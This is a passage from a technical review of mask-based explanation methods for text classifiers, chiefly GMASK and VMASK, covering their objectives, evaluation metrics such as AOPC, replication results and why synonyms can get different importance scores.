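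Grouping has its largest effect on how often related words are kept together. In the table, "sleeps" and "runs" are both present in 58% of masks. If the words were masked independently with the same scores, both would be present in 0.73 × 0.66, or 48%, of masks.

The gap is wider early in training, when no word stands out yet. Suppose every word has a 10% chance of being kept. Independent masks would keep both "sleeps" and "runs" in only 1% of draws, and in the rest the toy classifier would return 0.20, as if neither word mattered. If the two words always shared a group, they would be kept together in 10% of draws, so the contradiction would appear ten times as often in training. This only helps once the two words are in the same group.

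### What the training has to prevent

A mask that explains a prediction should preserve it, so the core of the objective is the probability the classifier assigns to its original label ŷ when given the masked pair. This objective alone allows a useless mask. If every word is in group 1 and group 1 is always the important one, the classifier receives the full text and its prediction stays the same, but the mask doesn't show which words mattered.

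One objective that rules this out is

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P(\hat y\mid W\odot x)\bigr]+\gamma_1 H(\bar Z)-\gamma_2 H(G),$$

where W is the sampled mask, H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, and the two γ are weights. Z̄ is the average group membership of the words in a sentence. Rewarding its entropy spreads the words over the groups, and computing it for each sentence separately encourages every group to take words from both. Penalising the entropy of G concentrates the importance on a few groups. In the table, that entropy is 0.61, while three equally important groups would give 1.10.

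If the weight γ₁ is too large, words that belong together may end up in different groups just to even out the group sizes. If γ₂ is too large, one group may take all the importance in a pair that contains two contradictions, such as "The man sleeps" and "The woman runs". The number of groups must also be chosen, and nothing in a sentence pair determines it in advance.

### Two classifiers and four datasets

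Chen, Feng and colleagues tested GMASK on a decomposable attention model and on BERT. The decomposable attention model softly matches each word of one sentence with words of the other, compares the matches and adds up the results, so relations between words are built into its design. BERT reads both sentences as one sequence and can relate any word to any other in every layer.

The experiments used four datasets. e-SNLI covers natural language inference and includes explanations written by people, while Quora, QQP and MRPC cover paraphrase identification. The conclusion was that GMASK explains both classifiers faithfully. But Quora and QQP both consist of question pairs from the same website, so the texts are less varied than the number of datasets suggests.

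A test supports that conclusion more strongly if it can detect a missing partner word. Suppose two explanations of the toy prediction both rank "sleeps" first, but one ranks "runs" second and the other ranks "The" second. Deleting "sleeps" lowers the probability to 0.20, and deleting either second word doesn't change it further, so both explanations get an AOPC of (0.70 + 0.70)/3, or 0.47. Post-hoc accuracy, which keeps only the selected words, does distinguish them, because "sleeps" and "runs" give 0.90, while "sleeps" and "The" give 0.20 and lose the label. It is therefore the more informative test for a method meant to find related words.

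AOPC also can't be used to determine whether GMASK explains BERT better than it explains the decomposable attention model, because the range of possible scores depends on the model. In an artificial example from *Normalized AOPC*, the best score that any explanation can reach is 0.6 for a model that responds if either input of a pair is present, and 0.925 for one that responds only if both are. Comparing several explanation methods on the same classifier is safer. The rankings of methods by raw and normalized scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.81 on SNLI, the inference dataset that e-SNLI extends, and at least 0.90 on the four other datasets.

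### Groups that stay groups

There is a theoretical argument for groups in You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*. They show that scores for single features cannot add up to the right answer when features work only in combination. Two words are enough to see why. Let the target be 1 when "sleeps" and "runs" are both present and 0 otherwise, and give the words the scores a and b. With only "sleeps" present, the error is |a|. With only "runs" it is |b|, and with both it is |1 − a − b|. Whatever the scores,

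$$|a|+|b|+|1-a-b|\;\ge\;1.$$

A single score of 1 for the group, counted only when both words are present, has no error. You et al. prove a lower bound for larger functions of this kind, and in their calculations it grows exponentially with the number of features.

But this argument supports explanations that keep the groups, and GMASK uses the groups to find important words but omits them from its output. For each test example, the code that Chen, Feng and colleagues released saves a list of words and their positions in order of importance. For "The man sleeps" and "The woman runs", all four content words might rank high, but the list wouldn't show that "man" goes with "woman" and "sleeps" with "runs".

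Sum-of-Parts keeps its groups separate until the final prediction. It learns up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the input, runs a frozen classifier on each one, and predicts from a weighted sum of the results. The groups can overlap, so a word can take part in several relations. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, its error rate with a BERT classifier was 36.6%, compared with 31.8% for the same BERT on the full text. The 36.6% was the lowest error among the explainable models, but a version of RISE, a post-hoc method, matched it with a single group made of its top 20% of words. For text, the theory still supports using several groups more strongly than the results do.

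Another approach is to score word pairs first and form groups afterwards. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) collected people's judgements of which phrases in two texts are relevant to each other, and proposed a way to extract such links from a model. Their method builds a network of words connected by their interaction scores, then searches for tightly connected clusters. The resulting phrase pairs are easier to read than isolated words, but the method still requires the computation to score the word pairs.

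Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations made of single words, word pairs and phrase pairs. They did not include GMASK, but their results are relevant to what grouping can be expected to achieve. They ran twelve comparisons, using two datasets (SNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER), two models (BERT and BART, a related transformer) and three scoring techniques. To keep the comparisons fair, they let every type of explanation highlight the same number of words.

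When they removed the highlighted words, single words did best in seven comparisons and word pairs in five. When they kept only the highlighted words, phrase pairs did best in seven and single words in three. This roughly matches the toy example, where removing one word of a pair is enough to break a prediction but both are needed to sustain it. Sun and colleagues attribute the result to the coherence of phrases, which carry more context, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations. The advantage was also uneven, as word pairs and phrase pairs struggled to beat randomly chosen words on the second test with the longer FEVER texts.

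Phrase pairs were the most useful in nine of the twelve comparisons for training a second model to imitate the first, improving its F1 score by up to 7.9 points. That is a reason to show people the links between words, which a flat ranking leaves out. Even if its groups were shown, a mask like the one in the table would give only one importance value per group. It wouldn't show whether the words support or count against the predicted label, or whether one word matters only because of the other. Sun notes that later work treats such relations as asymmetric for this reason.

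### A group belongs to one input

GMASK forms its groups within one sentence pair, so being synonyms is not enough to put two words in the same group. In the paraphrase pair "How do I buy a car?" and "How do I purchase a car?", "buy" and "purchase" can share a group and get similar scores because they occur in the same input and the classifier relates them there.

Suppose "The man sleeps" becomes "The man dozes" and GMASK explains the new pair. "Sleeps" and "dozes" never appear together, so no common group ties their scores. Even if the group importances stayed the same, "dozes" might belong to group 1 with a probability of only 0.50 and to the other two groups with 0.25 each. Its score would then be 0.45, compared with 0.73 for "sleeps". The score of "runs" could also change, even though the word itself is still there, because its best partner is now a different word.

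Relations between words can also change when the words stay the same. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions and varied only the surrounding template, for example by changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS". They measured interactions with a formula like the one above, extended to any number of words. For the question of which animal does not lay eggs, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" together barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

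In case studies by Qin and colleagues, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. They count an interaction as unstable if its sign flips or its size more than doubles or halves. Interactions among many words were the least stable. Qin and colleagues measured interactions directly, on much larger models than GMASK's, so their results don't show how much a learned group would change. The results do suggest that treating words as a unit won't keep an explanation stable if the unit's own effect depends on the surrounding wording.

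To give "sleeps" and "dozes" the same importance in two different texts, a method must link the two words before processing either text, for example through fixed groups based on the distance between word embeddings.

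## VMASK: one learned score for each word in the vocabulary

VMASK gives each word in the vocabulary one importance score, which applies to every text. Chen and Ji proposed it in 2020 after noticing that two classifiers with nearly the same design can classify a text equally well but yield explanations of very different quality. For the review "An exceedingly clever piece of cinema", LIME picked out "clever" as a key word for one classifier but not for the other. Chen and Ji concluded that how easily a classifier can be explained depends on the classifier itself, and that training could improve it. They designed VMASK to do this without human annotations.

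VMASK's only change to the network is a mask layer between the embeddings and the layers that follow. The mask layer contains a selector, a single-layer network that takes one word's embedding and outputs p, the probability of keeping that word. The selector uses no other part of the text, and Chen and Ji freeze the embeddings, so after training each word has the same p in every text. This p is the word's global importance score. Their IMDB vocabulary has 29,571 words, and one could print the scores for all of them after training without classifying any reviews.

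During training, the layer draws a 0 or a 1 for each word according to its p and multiplies the embedding by the draw. With R for the row of draws and x for the embeddings of the text, the rest of the network receives

$$Z = R\odot x .$$

The selector and the classifier learn together from the correct labels. L2X, by contrast, learns from the outputs of a finished classifier.

### From the information bottleneck to a training objective

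The objective comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data without losing what matters for a task. The masked text Z should reveal as much as possible about the class Y and as little as possible about the full text X:

$$\max\; I(Z;Y)-\beta\, I(Z;X).$$

I is mutual information, as in L2X, and β weights the second aim against the first. Nobody can compute either mutual information term exactly for a neural network, so Chen and Ji replace each with a computable bound.

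The bound on the first quantity is the one from L2X, with the correct class in place of a finished classifier's output:

$$I(Z;Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(y\mid Z)\bigr]+H(Y).$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class before anyone sees the text. It depends only on the data, and training can ignore it.

The second quantity needs a bound from above, because the objective subtracts it. I(Z;X) is the average distance between two distributions: that of the masked versions of one text, q(Z | x), and that of the masked versions of all texts together, q(Z). The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The overall distribution q(Z) is the part that nobody can compute. Putting any fixed distribution p₀ in its place can only increase the average distance:

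$$I(Z;X)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(Z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_0(Z)\bigr].$$

Chen and Ji then rewrite this in terms of the mask R instead of the masked text Z, and choose a p₀ that keeps every word with probability 0.5. They call this a non-informative prior, since it starts every word off as neither important nor unimportant. For a single word with keep probability p, the divergence becomes

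$$p\log\frac{p}{0.5}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.5}=\log 2-H(p),$$

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the draw. Subtracting the divergence is therefore the same as adding the entropy, apart from the constant log 2. What remains is the objective that VMASK trains on:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(y\mid R,x)\bigr]+\beta\sum_t H(p_{x_t}).$$

The first term rewards the network for classifying the masked text correctly, and the second rewards it for leaving the draws uncertain. Chen and Ji estimate the first term from one random mask per text at each step and use the Gumbel-softmax relaxation to get a gradient through the draw. They phase in the second term because, if it is too strong too early, every word can settle at 0.5 before the classifier has learned which words are useful.

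### Irrelevant words are halved

The entropy H(p) peaks at 0.693 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.325 at p = 0.9 and to 0 at p = 0 and p = 1. Raising a word's score from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore lowers the entropy term by 0.368β each time the word occurs, which is worthwhile only if keeping the word makes the correct class sufficiently more probable. Because the curve is symmetrical, lowering a useless word's score from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the term by the same amount without improving accuracy, so the score stays at 0.5.

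For a single word, with the classifier and the other words held fixed, the best score has a simple formula:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\beta}}.$$

Δ is the average increase in the log probability of the correct class when the word is present. Here are the scores for "a fantastic movie" in the toy network from the background section, with β = 0.2 and "positive" as the correct class:

| Word | Probability of "positive" with the word | Without the word | Δ | Score |
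|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fantastic" | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.493 | 0.92 |
| "movie" | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.022 | 0.53 |
| "a" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |

The formula is only a guide to real training, where the classifier adapts to the masks and one small selector scores the whole vocabulary. Still, it shows that 0.5 is the neutral score and that a word scores lower only if its presence tends to make the correct class less probable. The size of a score also depends on β. With β = 1, "fantastic" would get 0.62 instead of 0.92, so scores from models trained with different values of β aren't directly comparable.

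Chen and Ji's results fit this account. In their plot of word scores for an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the ten most frequent words all scored around 0.5, while the top sentiment words scored above 0.8.

During training, a word with a score of 0.5 is masked out in half the draws. The finished classifier multiplies the word's embedding by the score instead, so the word enters every text at half strength. The classifier therefore still receives every word and can use the weakened ones, as the DNA classifier of Berman and colleagues did. In 2022, Chen and Ji described these masks as masking out irrelevant or unimportant words, which is true only of about half the draws in training.

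This result is odd for a method meant to limit how much of the text gets through, and it comes from the step from Z to R. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) derived nearly the same objective for masks over whole sentences in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*. They point out that the divergence term only makes the mask independent of the text. A mask of all ones meets that condition without removing any text.

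A short calculation shows what the step leaves out. Suppose p₀ treats a kept word as an ordinary draw from the language, in which the word w has frequency P(w). The divergence for the masked text is then

$$\log 2-H(p)+p\,\log\frac{1}{P(w)}.$$

The last term is the information that a kept word gives away by being that word and no other. With this term included, the best score for a useless word satisfies p/(1 − p) = P(w). A word that makes up 5% of all text would get a score of about 0.05, and a rarer one would get even less. So the full bottleneck would remove irrelevant words almost completely, and it is the simplified version that leaves them at 0.5. (Paranjape and colleagues have a similar term in their derivation, but they write it with the fixed rate of the prior in place of p, which makes it a constant that they can drop.)

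Paranjape and colleagues get short selections by setting the prior below 0.5. If people mark 10% of a text as relevant, the prior can be 0.1, and the score of an irrelevant sentence then moves towards 0.1. At test time, the predictor receives only the top-scoring share of sentences, which lowers accuracy. On film reviews, their model's F1 score was 84.0, against 91.0 for a comparable model that used the full text. VMASK doesn't face this trade-off in the same way, because its classifier keeps the low-scoring words.

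With a prior of 0.5, the entropy term favours zeros no more than ones. *E-VarM* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which extends VMASK, keeps this prior but describes the term as making the masks sparse, with more zeros.

### Small but consistent gains in accuracy

Chen and Ji tested VMASK with a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on seven datasets. IMDB, Yelp, SST-1 and SST-2 are reviews to classify by sentiment, with five grades in SST-1 and two classes in the others. AG News has four news topics, TREC has six types of question, and Subj asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective. The figures are test accuracy in percent, without and with VMASK:

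| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.06 → 90.10 | 88.39 → 90.07 | 91.80 → 93.04 |
| SST-1 | 46.32 → 48.92 | 43.84 → 44.12 | 53.43 → 54.53 |
| SST-2 | 85.50 → 85.78 | 83.74 → 84.35 | 92.25 → 92.26 |
| Yelp | 94.32 → 94.53 | 95.06 → 95.41 | 96.42 → 96.80 |
| AG News | 91.30 → 91.60 | 91.03 → 92.19 | 93.59 → 94.24 |
| TREC | 92.40 → 93.02 | 90.40 → 90.80 | 96.40 → 97.00 |
| Subj | 92.80 → 93.50 | 90.20 → 91.20 | 95.10 → 96.40 |

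Accuracy rose with VMASK in all 21 comparisons, by 0.8 points on average. Any one of these gains could be luck. TREC has only 500 test questions, so BERT's 0.6-point gain there is three questions. The largest gain, 2.6 points for the CNN on SST-1, doesn't appear on the validation data, where the same model did slightly worse with VMASK (44.78%) than without it (45.09%). But accuracy rose in the other 20 validation comparisons, and such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance. VMASK also adds little training time. An epoch of BERT on IMDB took 774 seconds with it and 717 without.

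It is less clear whether the learned scores caused the improvement. Deleting random words during training is a known way to stop a network from relying too heavily on any one of them, and Chen and Ji describe VMASK as a generalised form of this, in which each word has its own deletion rate. They didn't run the natural control, a classifier that deletes every word with the same probability. (All their models used ordinary dropout, but that isn't the same as deleting whole words at the rates VMASK does.) *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (2025) later argued for the uniform version, which replaces each token with a mask marker at the same probability during training and learns no scores. If uniform masking gives most of the benefit, the accuracy figures are not evidence that VMASK found the right words.

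According to the instructions for their code, Chen and Ji first trained an ordinary BERT on each task, then loaded its word embeddings to train the VMASK version. The VMASK version therefore started from embeddings already tuned to the task, which may explain part of its lead in the BERT comparison.

Chen and Ji also report large accuracy losses for L2X. The LSTM fell from 88.39% to 67.45% on IMDB and from 90.40% to 46.00% on TREC. The published L2X leaves the classifier alone and so can't change its accuracy, but Chen and Ji built a variant in which a single-layer network weights every word, with no cutoff after the top k, and trained it together with the classifier on the correct labels. Such a network could do about as well as the baseline by giving all words roughly equal weight, so a loss of 21 points suggests that something went wrong in training. The results are therefore very weak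 evidence about the original method. Chen and Ji also adapted another post-hoc method for training, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), which weakens words by adding noise to their embeddings. It stayed close to the baseline on most datasets.

### A higher AOPC for a different classifier

To test whether VMASK makes a classifier easier to explain, Chen and Ji applied two post-hoc methods, LIME and SampleShapley, to the classifiers with and without it. SampleShapley estimates how much a word contributes on average when added to random subsets of the other words. They computed the AOPC for the five top-ranked words. AOPC was higher with VMASK in 39 of 42 comparisons, equal in one and slightly lower in two. The largest difference was for BERT with LIME on SST-2, where it rose from 35.89 to 46.87. On Yelp, for BERT with LIME, it rose only from 6.30 to 6.49.

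Chen and Ji take this as proof of better interpretability. *Normalized AOPC* lists their paper among eleven that compare AOPC between different models, and argues that such comparisons can mislead. One of its examples has two linear models, each with four inputs equal to 1:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4 .$$

Each input's exact importance here is its coefficient. Removing the inputs of f₁ one at a time, from most to least important, lowers its output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂ the cumulative falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but f₂ scores higher because it depends mostly on one input.

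VMASK trains a classifier to work when random words are missing and to rely on words that are informative by themselves. This could easily turn a classifier like f₁ into one like f₂, which would raise the AOPC without making LIME any more accurate. The change may still be useful, because a decision that depends on a few words is easier to summarize briefly, but that is a property of the new classifier and doesn't help explain the original one.

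The lack of normalisation seems to matter more on some datasets than on others. *Normalized AOPC* compared the rankings of models before and after correcting for each model's possible range. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.93 on IMDB and 0.89 on SST-2, but only 0.25 on AG News, where VMASK had one of its more impressive results (from 5.66 to 9.03 for the CNN with LIME). These correlations come from a handful of models per dataset, none of them trained with VMASK, so they give a reason to doubt Chen and Ji's numbers but can't be used to correct them.

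Some of Chen and Ji's evidence is about plausibility. They added up LIME's scores over many IMDB reviews to find each classifier's most important words overall. The top three were "live", "butcher" and "thrilling" for ordinary BERT, and "powerful", "thrilling" and "outstanding" for BERT with VMASK. The VMASK list looks better, and if LIME is right, the VMASK classifier probably is better. But "butcher" could be an accurate explanation if ordinary BERT does rely on that word.

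### Two words out of 268

Chen and Ji tested the global scores more directly by measuring post-hoc accuracy using only the highest-scoring words of each test text. With two words, the CNN and the LSTM reached about 80%, even on IMDB, where the average review has 268 words. BERT needed more words, and Chen and Ji suggest this is probably because it uses more context.

VMASK beat IBA on this measure, but IBA is a weak baseline. A comparison with a ready-made list of sentiment words, or with the words most strongly associated with either class in the training data, would have been more informative. On a balanced two-class dataset, even a classifier that ignored the words would agree with its earlier label about half the time.

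One point in favour of this test is that VMASK can't easily get a good result on it by encoding the class in its choice of words, as L2X can. To make L2X's choices in the four two-word reviews, VMASK would have to score "very" above "good", "good" above "not", "not" above "bad" and "bad" above "very". No ranking can meet all four conditions, because together they would put "very" above itself. The draws in training leave even less room for such encoding, since the draw for each word depends only on that word.

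Chen and Ji also checked that VMASK wasn't simply picking common words. The correlation between a word's score and its frequency lay between −0.079 and 0.028 for every classifier and dataset. This rules out little more than a linear relationship, because word frequencies are so uneven that a few very common words dominate the calculation, and the scores of rare words could vary widely without affecting it. The plot for Yelp is more informative because it shows rare words such as "funnest" and "craveable" among the ten highest scores.

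Those two words make it unclear what "global importance" means. They occur too rarely for the classifier to have learned much from them individually. The selector works from embeddings, so their scores probably come from their similarity to other enthusiastic words. The score also measures how useful a word is when it occurs, regardless of how often it occurs, so a classifier could be almost as accurate without "craveable". Yan and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind on IMDB in *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*. Removing the top 20, 40 and 60 words according to VMASK reduced accuracy by only 1.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. Removing the top words from their own method, HINT, which groups sentences by topic, reduced it by 1.2%, 3.8% and 4.6%.

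### What a single score can't express

VMASK gives each word one score, so its explanations can't show that a word mattered more than usual in a particular text. "Good" has the same score in "a good film" and in "not a good film", where "not" reverses its meaning. "Not" has the same score there as in "whether or not you liked the book". A word with several senses, such as "cold", also has only one score. The classifier can still handle these differences because it reads the masked words in context.

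The score also doesn't show which label a word supports. Yan and colleagues give the example of a film review that criticises the acting and script but praises the soundtrack. VMASK highlights both "junk" and "enjoy", so a reader can't tell from the highlights which label the classifier chose. Three raters with computing degrees still gave VMASK's explanations of 100 texts an average of 4.13 out of 5 for how well they could guess the label from them, compared with 3.89 for an attention-based network and 4.37 for HINT. They also gave VMASK 4.06 for faithfulness, though ratings by people can only measure plausibility. Agreement between the raters was modest, with a kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect.

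VMASK did badly on beer reviews in which people had marked the relevant sentences. Only 16.0% of the words it selected for smell and 33.8% of those it selected for appearance fell within the marked passages. This is partly because VMASK selected scattered words, while the competing methods selected whole sentences. But a beer review covers appearance, smell and taste, and VMASK scores each word without using the surrounding sentence, so it can't distinguish which of the three a word like "nice" describes.

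Nothing in VMASK's objective requires synonyms to get similar scores, either.

### Reruns by other groups

Yan and colleagues trained their own VMASK models on IMDB, on Yelp reviews by patients and on *Guardian* news articles. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points in all six comparisons. With BERT on IMDB, for instance, it went from 87.59% to 88.23%, about half the gain that Chen and Ji reported on a different split of the data.

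Ge and colleagues ran Chen and Ji's released code on ten datasets, and theirs is the most revealing rerun, because it includes tasks that go beyond sentiment and topic. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, QQP asks whether two questions mean the same, and CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical. Their own method, E-VarM, changes VMASK in two ways. It computes each mask from all of BERT's layers, so the mask depends on context, and it adds contrastive learning, which pulls texts of the same class together inside the network and pushes other texts away. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the datasets:

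| Dataset | BERT | With VMASK | With context-dependent masks | Full E-VarM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 91.75 | 92.06 | 92.67 | 92.73 |
| SST-2 | 90.44 | 91.21 | 92.04 | 92.37 |
| QNLI | 87.07 | 85.03 | 86.00 | 87.94 |
| QQP | 90.17 | 86.04 | 87.21 | 91.08 |
| CoLA | 82.45 | 79.41 | 80.19 | 83.99 |

VMASK matched or slightly beat BERT on all seven sentiment, topic and subjectivity datasets, which supports the original finding. On the other three tasks, it scored 2 to 4 points lower than BERT. One reason is that whether a sentence is grammatical can depend on an "of" or a "the", which VMASK is likely to treat as dispensable. Another is that the evidence in a pair of questions often lies in two words together, and VMASK draws their masks independently.

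Ge and colleagues attribute the losses to VMASK using only word embeddings. Their table only partly supports this. Context-dependent masks recovered about one point on each of the three tasks but still did worse than BERT with no mask, and the rest of the improvement came with contrastive learning. So some of the damage probably comes from dropping words at random during training, however well the method chooses them.

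Long documents are another difficult case. In *Interpretable Research Replication Prediction via Variational Contextual Consistency Sentence Masking*, Luo, Meng and colleagues (2022) tried to predict from the text of a social science paper whether its result would replicate. The papers average about 10,000 words, and a few hundred highlighted words scattered over that length are hard to read. Luo and colleagues therefore masked whole sentences, using an LSTM to decide on each one in the context of the others. With BERT, this gave 68.69% accuracy, compared with 65.66% for word masks, a difference of only three papers in a test set of 99. Sentence masking also trained on 2,170 unlabelled papers, and without them its accuracy was the same as that of word masks. Its lead was similar on 2,998 human rights cases (87.66% against 85.06%), which makes the advantage more credible, though it again used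 extra unlabelled texts.

None of these three groups tried VMASK on anything larger than BERT. It would be awkward to use on the large language models of 2026, because it trains the whole network along with the mask, and many of those models are available only as a service that doesn't give access to the weights. Even with access, each new task would need its own training run and list of scores. Berman and colleagues' mask network avoids retraining the classifier, but the same token can get different values in different places, so it has no global scores.

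## Why a word and its synonym can receive different scores

VMASK scores each word separately, so it can give a word a high score and its synonym a low one. Chen and Ji illustrate this in their 2022 paper with a diagram of a positive film review. The mask keeps "fantastic", and the classifier correctly predicts positive. When "marvelous" replaces "fantastic", the mask drops the new word, and the classifier relies on the neutral word "movie" and gets the review wrong.

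The same paper gives a real example from a CNN without a mask. When "a very bad sign" became "a very wicked sign", the CNN's prediction changed from negative to positive, and Integrated Gradients scored "bad" and "wicked" as evidence for opposite classes. Chen and Ji had already put this CNN through ordinary adversarial training, in which they attacked it with word substitutions, added the altered texts to its training data with the correct labels, and trained it again. So masks aren't the only cause of such differences, and training on altered texts doesn't always remove them.

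### From an embedding to a score

In its simplest form, VMASK's selector multiplies the numbers in a word's embedding x by a set of weights w, adds up the results, and puts the sum (the logit) through the logistic function:

$$\varphi(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}.$$

In the toy network from the background section, "fantastic" has the embedding (2, 0.6). Let "marvelous" have (2, −2). The toy classifier uses only the first number, so without a mask it treats the two words alike. But a selector with the weights (0.8, 1) uses both numbers. Its logits are 2.2 for "fantastic" and −0.4 for "marvelous", which give scores of 0.90 and 0.40. If the mask is applied only to this word, the probability of "positive" is 0.88 for "a fantastic movie" and 0.73 for "a marvelous movie". This difference comes entirely from the selector. Both phrases are still classified as positive, but in a longer review, negative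 words could easily outweigh the weakened "marvelous".

VMASK's objective has no term that compares the scores of two words, so it doesn't discourage this. The only link between the scores is that they depend on the same weights w. Two logits can differ by at most the length of w times the distance between the embeddings, and the logistic function is never steeper than ¼, so

$$|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')|\;\le\;\tfrac14\,\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

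For "fantastic" and "marvelous", this bound is 0.83, and their scores differ by 0.50. Doubling the length of w would raise the bound to about 1.7, which is no constraint because scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The objective doesn't directly limit the length of w, but the entropy term limits it somewhat by pulling scores towards 0.5.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so many tiny differences can add up. Suppose two embeddings differ by 0.029 in each of 300 numbers, and every weight has a size of 0.3. If each difference has the same sign as its weight, the logits differ by 2.6, as they do for "fantastic" and "marvelous". If the signs are unrelated, the logits typically differ by about 0.15, which would change a score of 0.90 to about 0.89. Neighbouring words will therefore often get similar scores, but a particular pair may not.

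### Rare words

A difference in scores can also come from the training data. With β = 0.2, the formula for the best score in the VMASK section gives "fantastic" 0.90 if the word raises the log probability of the right class by 0.44 on average, and "marvelous" 0.40 if it lowers that log probability by 0.08. For a rare word, the average depends on very few texts. SST-2 has 6,920 training texts of about 19 words each and a vocabulary of nearly 14,000 words, or an average of fewer than ten occurrences per word. Most words occur far less often, because a few common ones take up much of the text. If "marvelous" appears in three reviews and two of them also complain about the plot, the word will look as if it doesn't help the classifier or even hurts it.

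The selector can make up for sparse data by generalising from similar embeddings, but rare words tend to have poor embeddings. *FRAGE* (2018) found that rare and common words occupied different regions in embeddings from both word2vec and a translation model, and that the embeddings of rare words reflected their frequency more than their meaning. Chen and Ji's LSTM and CNN start from word2vec embeddings, so their selectors may partly be responding to how common a word is. This makes the score less reliable but doesn't always lower it, since the rare word "craveable" was among VMASK's highest-scoring words on Yelp.

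BERT splits many words into several tokens, so a rare synonym may not have a score of its own. In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) collected 9,405 words from lists of synonyms and antonyms. Only 4,783 of them are single tokens in BERT.

Adversarial attacks are especially prone to these problems. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) compared four automated attacks with people who tried to fool a classifier by hand. The automated attacks tended to replace words with considerably rarer ones, such as "annoying" with "galling", while people did this much less. The pattern is regular enough that *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses it to detect altered texts by replacing rare words with more common ones of similar meaning.

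### Opposites with similar embeddings

Most embeddings come from the contexts in which words occur, and antonyms occur in nearly the same contexts as synonyms. People write both "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", an example from *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). In GloVe, another common set of embeddings, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

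The embeddings of "excellent" and "dreadful" differ only slightly. This does little harm to the selector, which should give both words high scores in film reviews, but the classifier has to use those small differences to put the words in opposite classes. A classifier sensitive enough to do that may also react to the small differences between "bad" and "wicked".

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, tried to repair the embeddings themselves. They define the distance d between two words as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so that d is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Counter-fitting starts from finished embeddings and adjusts them to minimise

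$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}}\max(0,\,1-d'_{uv})\;+\sum_{\text{synonyms}}d'_{uv}\;+\sum_{\text{neighbours}}\max(0,\,d'_{ij}-d_{ij}),$$

where d is the original distance and d′ the new one. If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start 0.3 apart, they incur a penalty of 0.7, which disappears once they are at right angles. Two synonyms at the same distance incur a penalty of 0.3, which disappears only when they point in the same direction. The last term stops words that were originally close from drifting apart.

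Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from existing word lists. After counter-fitting, "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among the nearest neighbours of "expensive". For GloVe, the rank correlation with people's judgements of word similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.58. The method depends on its word lists, but of eight badly misjudged pairs it corrected, five were not in the lists. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced a successor that also takes into account how moving a pair affects its relation to other words.

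Chen and Ji's selectors don't use counter-fitted embeddings, but Textfooler, one of their two attack programs, does. It replaces important words with close neighbours in the counter-fitted space. A replacement may be much further from the original word in the word2vec space, and the bound on the score difference depends on the word2vec distance. Giving the selector counter-fitted embeddings would bring listed synonyms closer together, although large weights could still separate their scores.

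Newer models also give synonym and antonym pairs much the same cosine similarities. Luisto found this in embeddings ranging from word2vec to OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models, and *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) found it in three language models, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. But when Diera and Scherp gave Llama a sentence containing both words, a simple linear classifier identified antonym pairs from the model's internal activations with 98% accuracy at the best layer. For synonym pairs it reached 74%. So a large model does represent whether two words are opposites, but cosine similarity doesn't capture it. VMASK's selector can't use this kind of information because it processes only one word at a time.

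### Equal masks, unequal treatment

Chen and Ji measured how much the scores of synonyms differ in two LSTMs trained on SST-2. One was trained with a penalty on differences between the scores of a word and its substitute, which is part of a method called FLAT, and the other was trained without it. They sampled 1,000 words, found ten synonyms for each in the counter-fitted embeddings, and compared the learned scores. The differences varied more widely without the penalty. Both models had trained on adversarial examples with the correct labels, so learning to classify the altered texts was not enough to make synonyms' scores similar.

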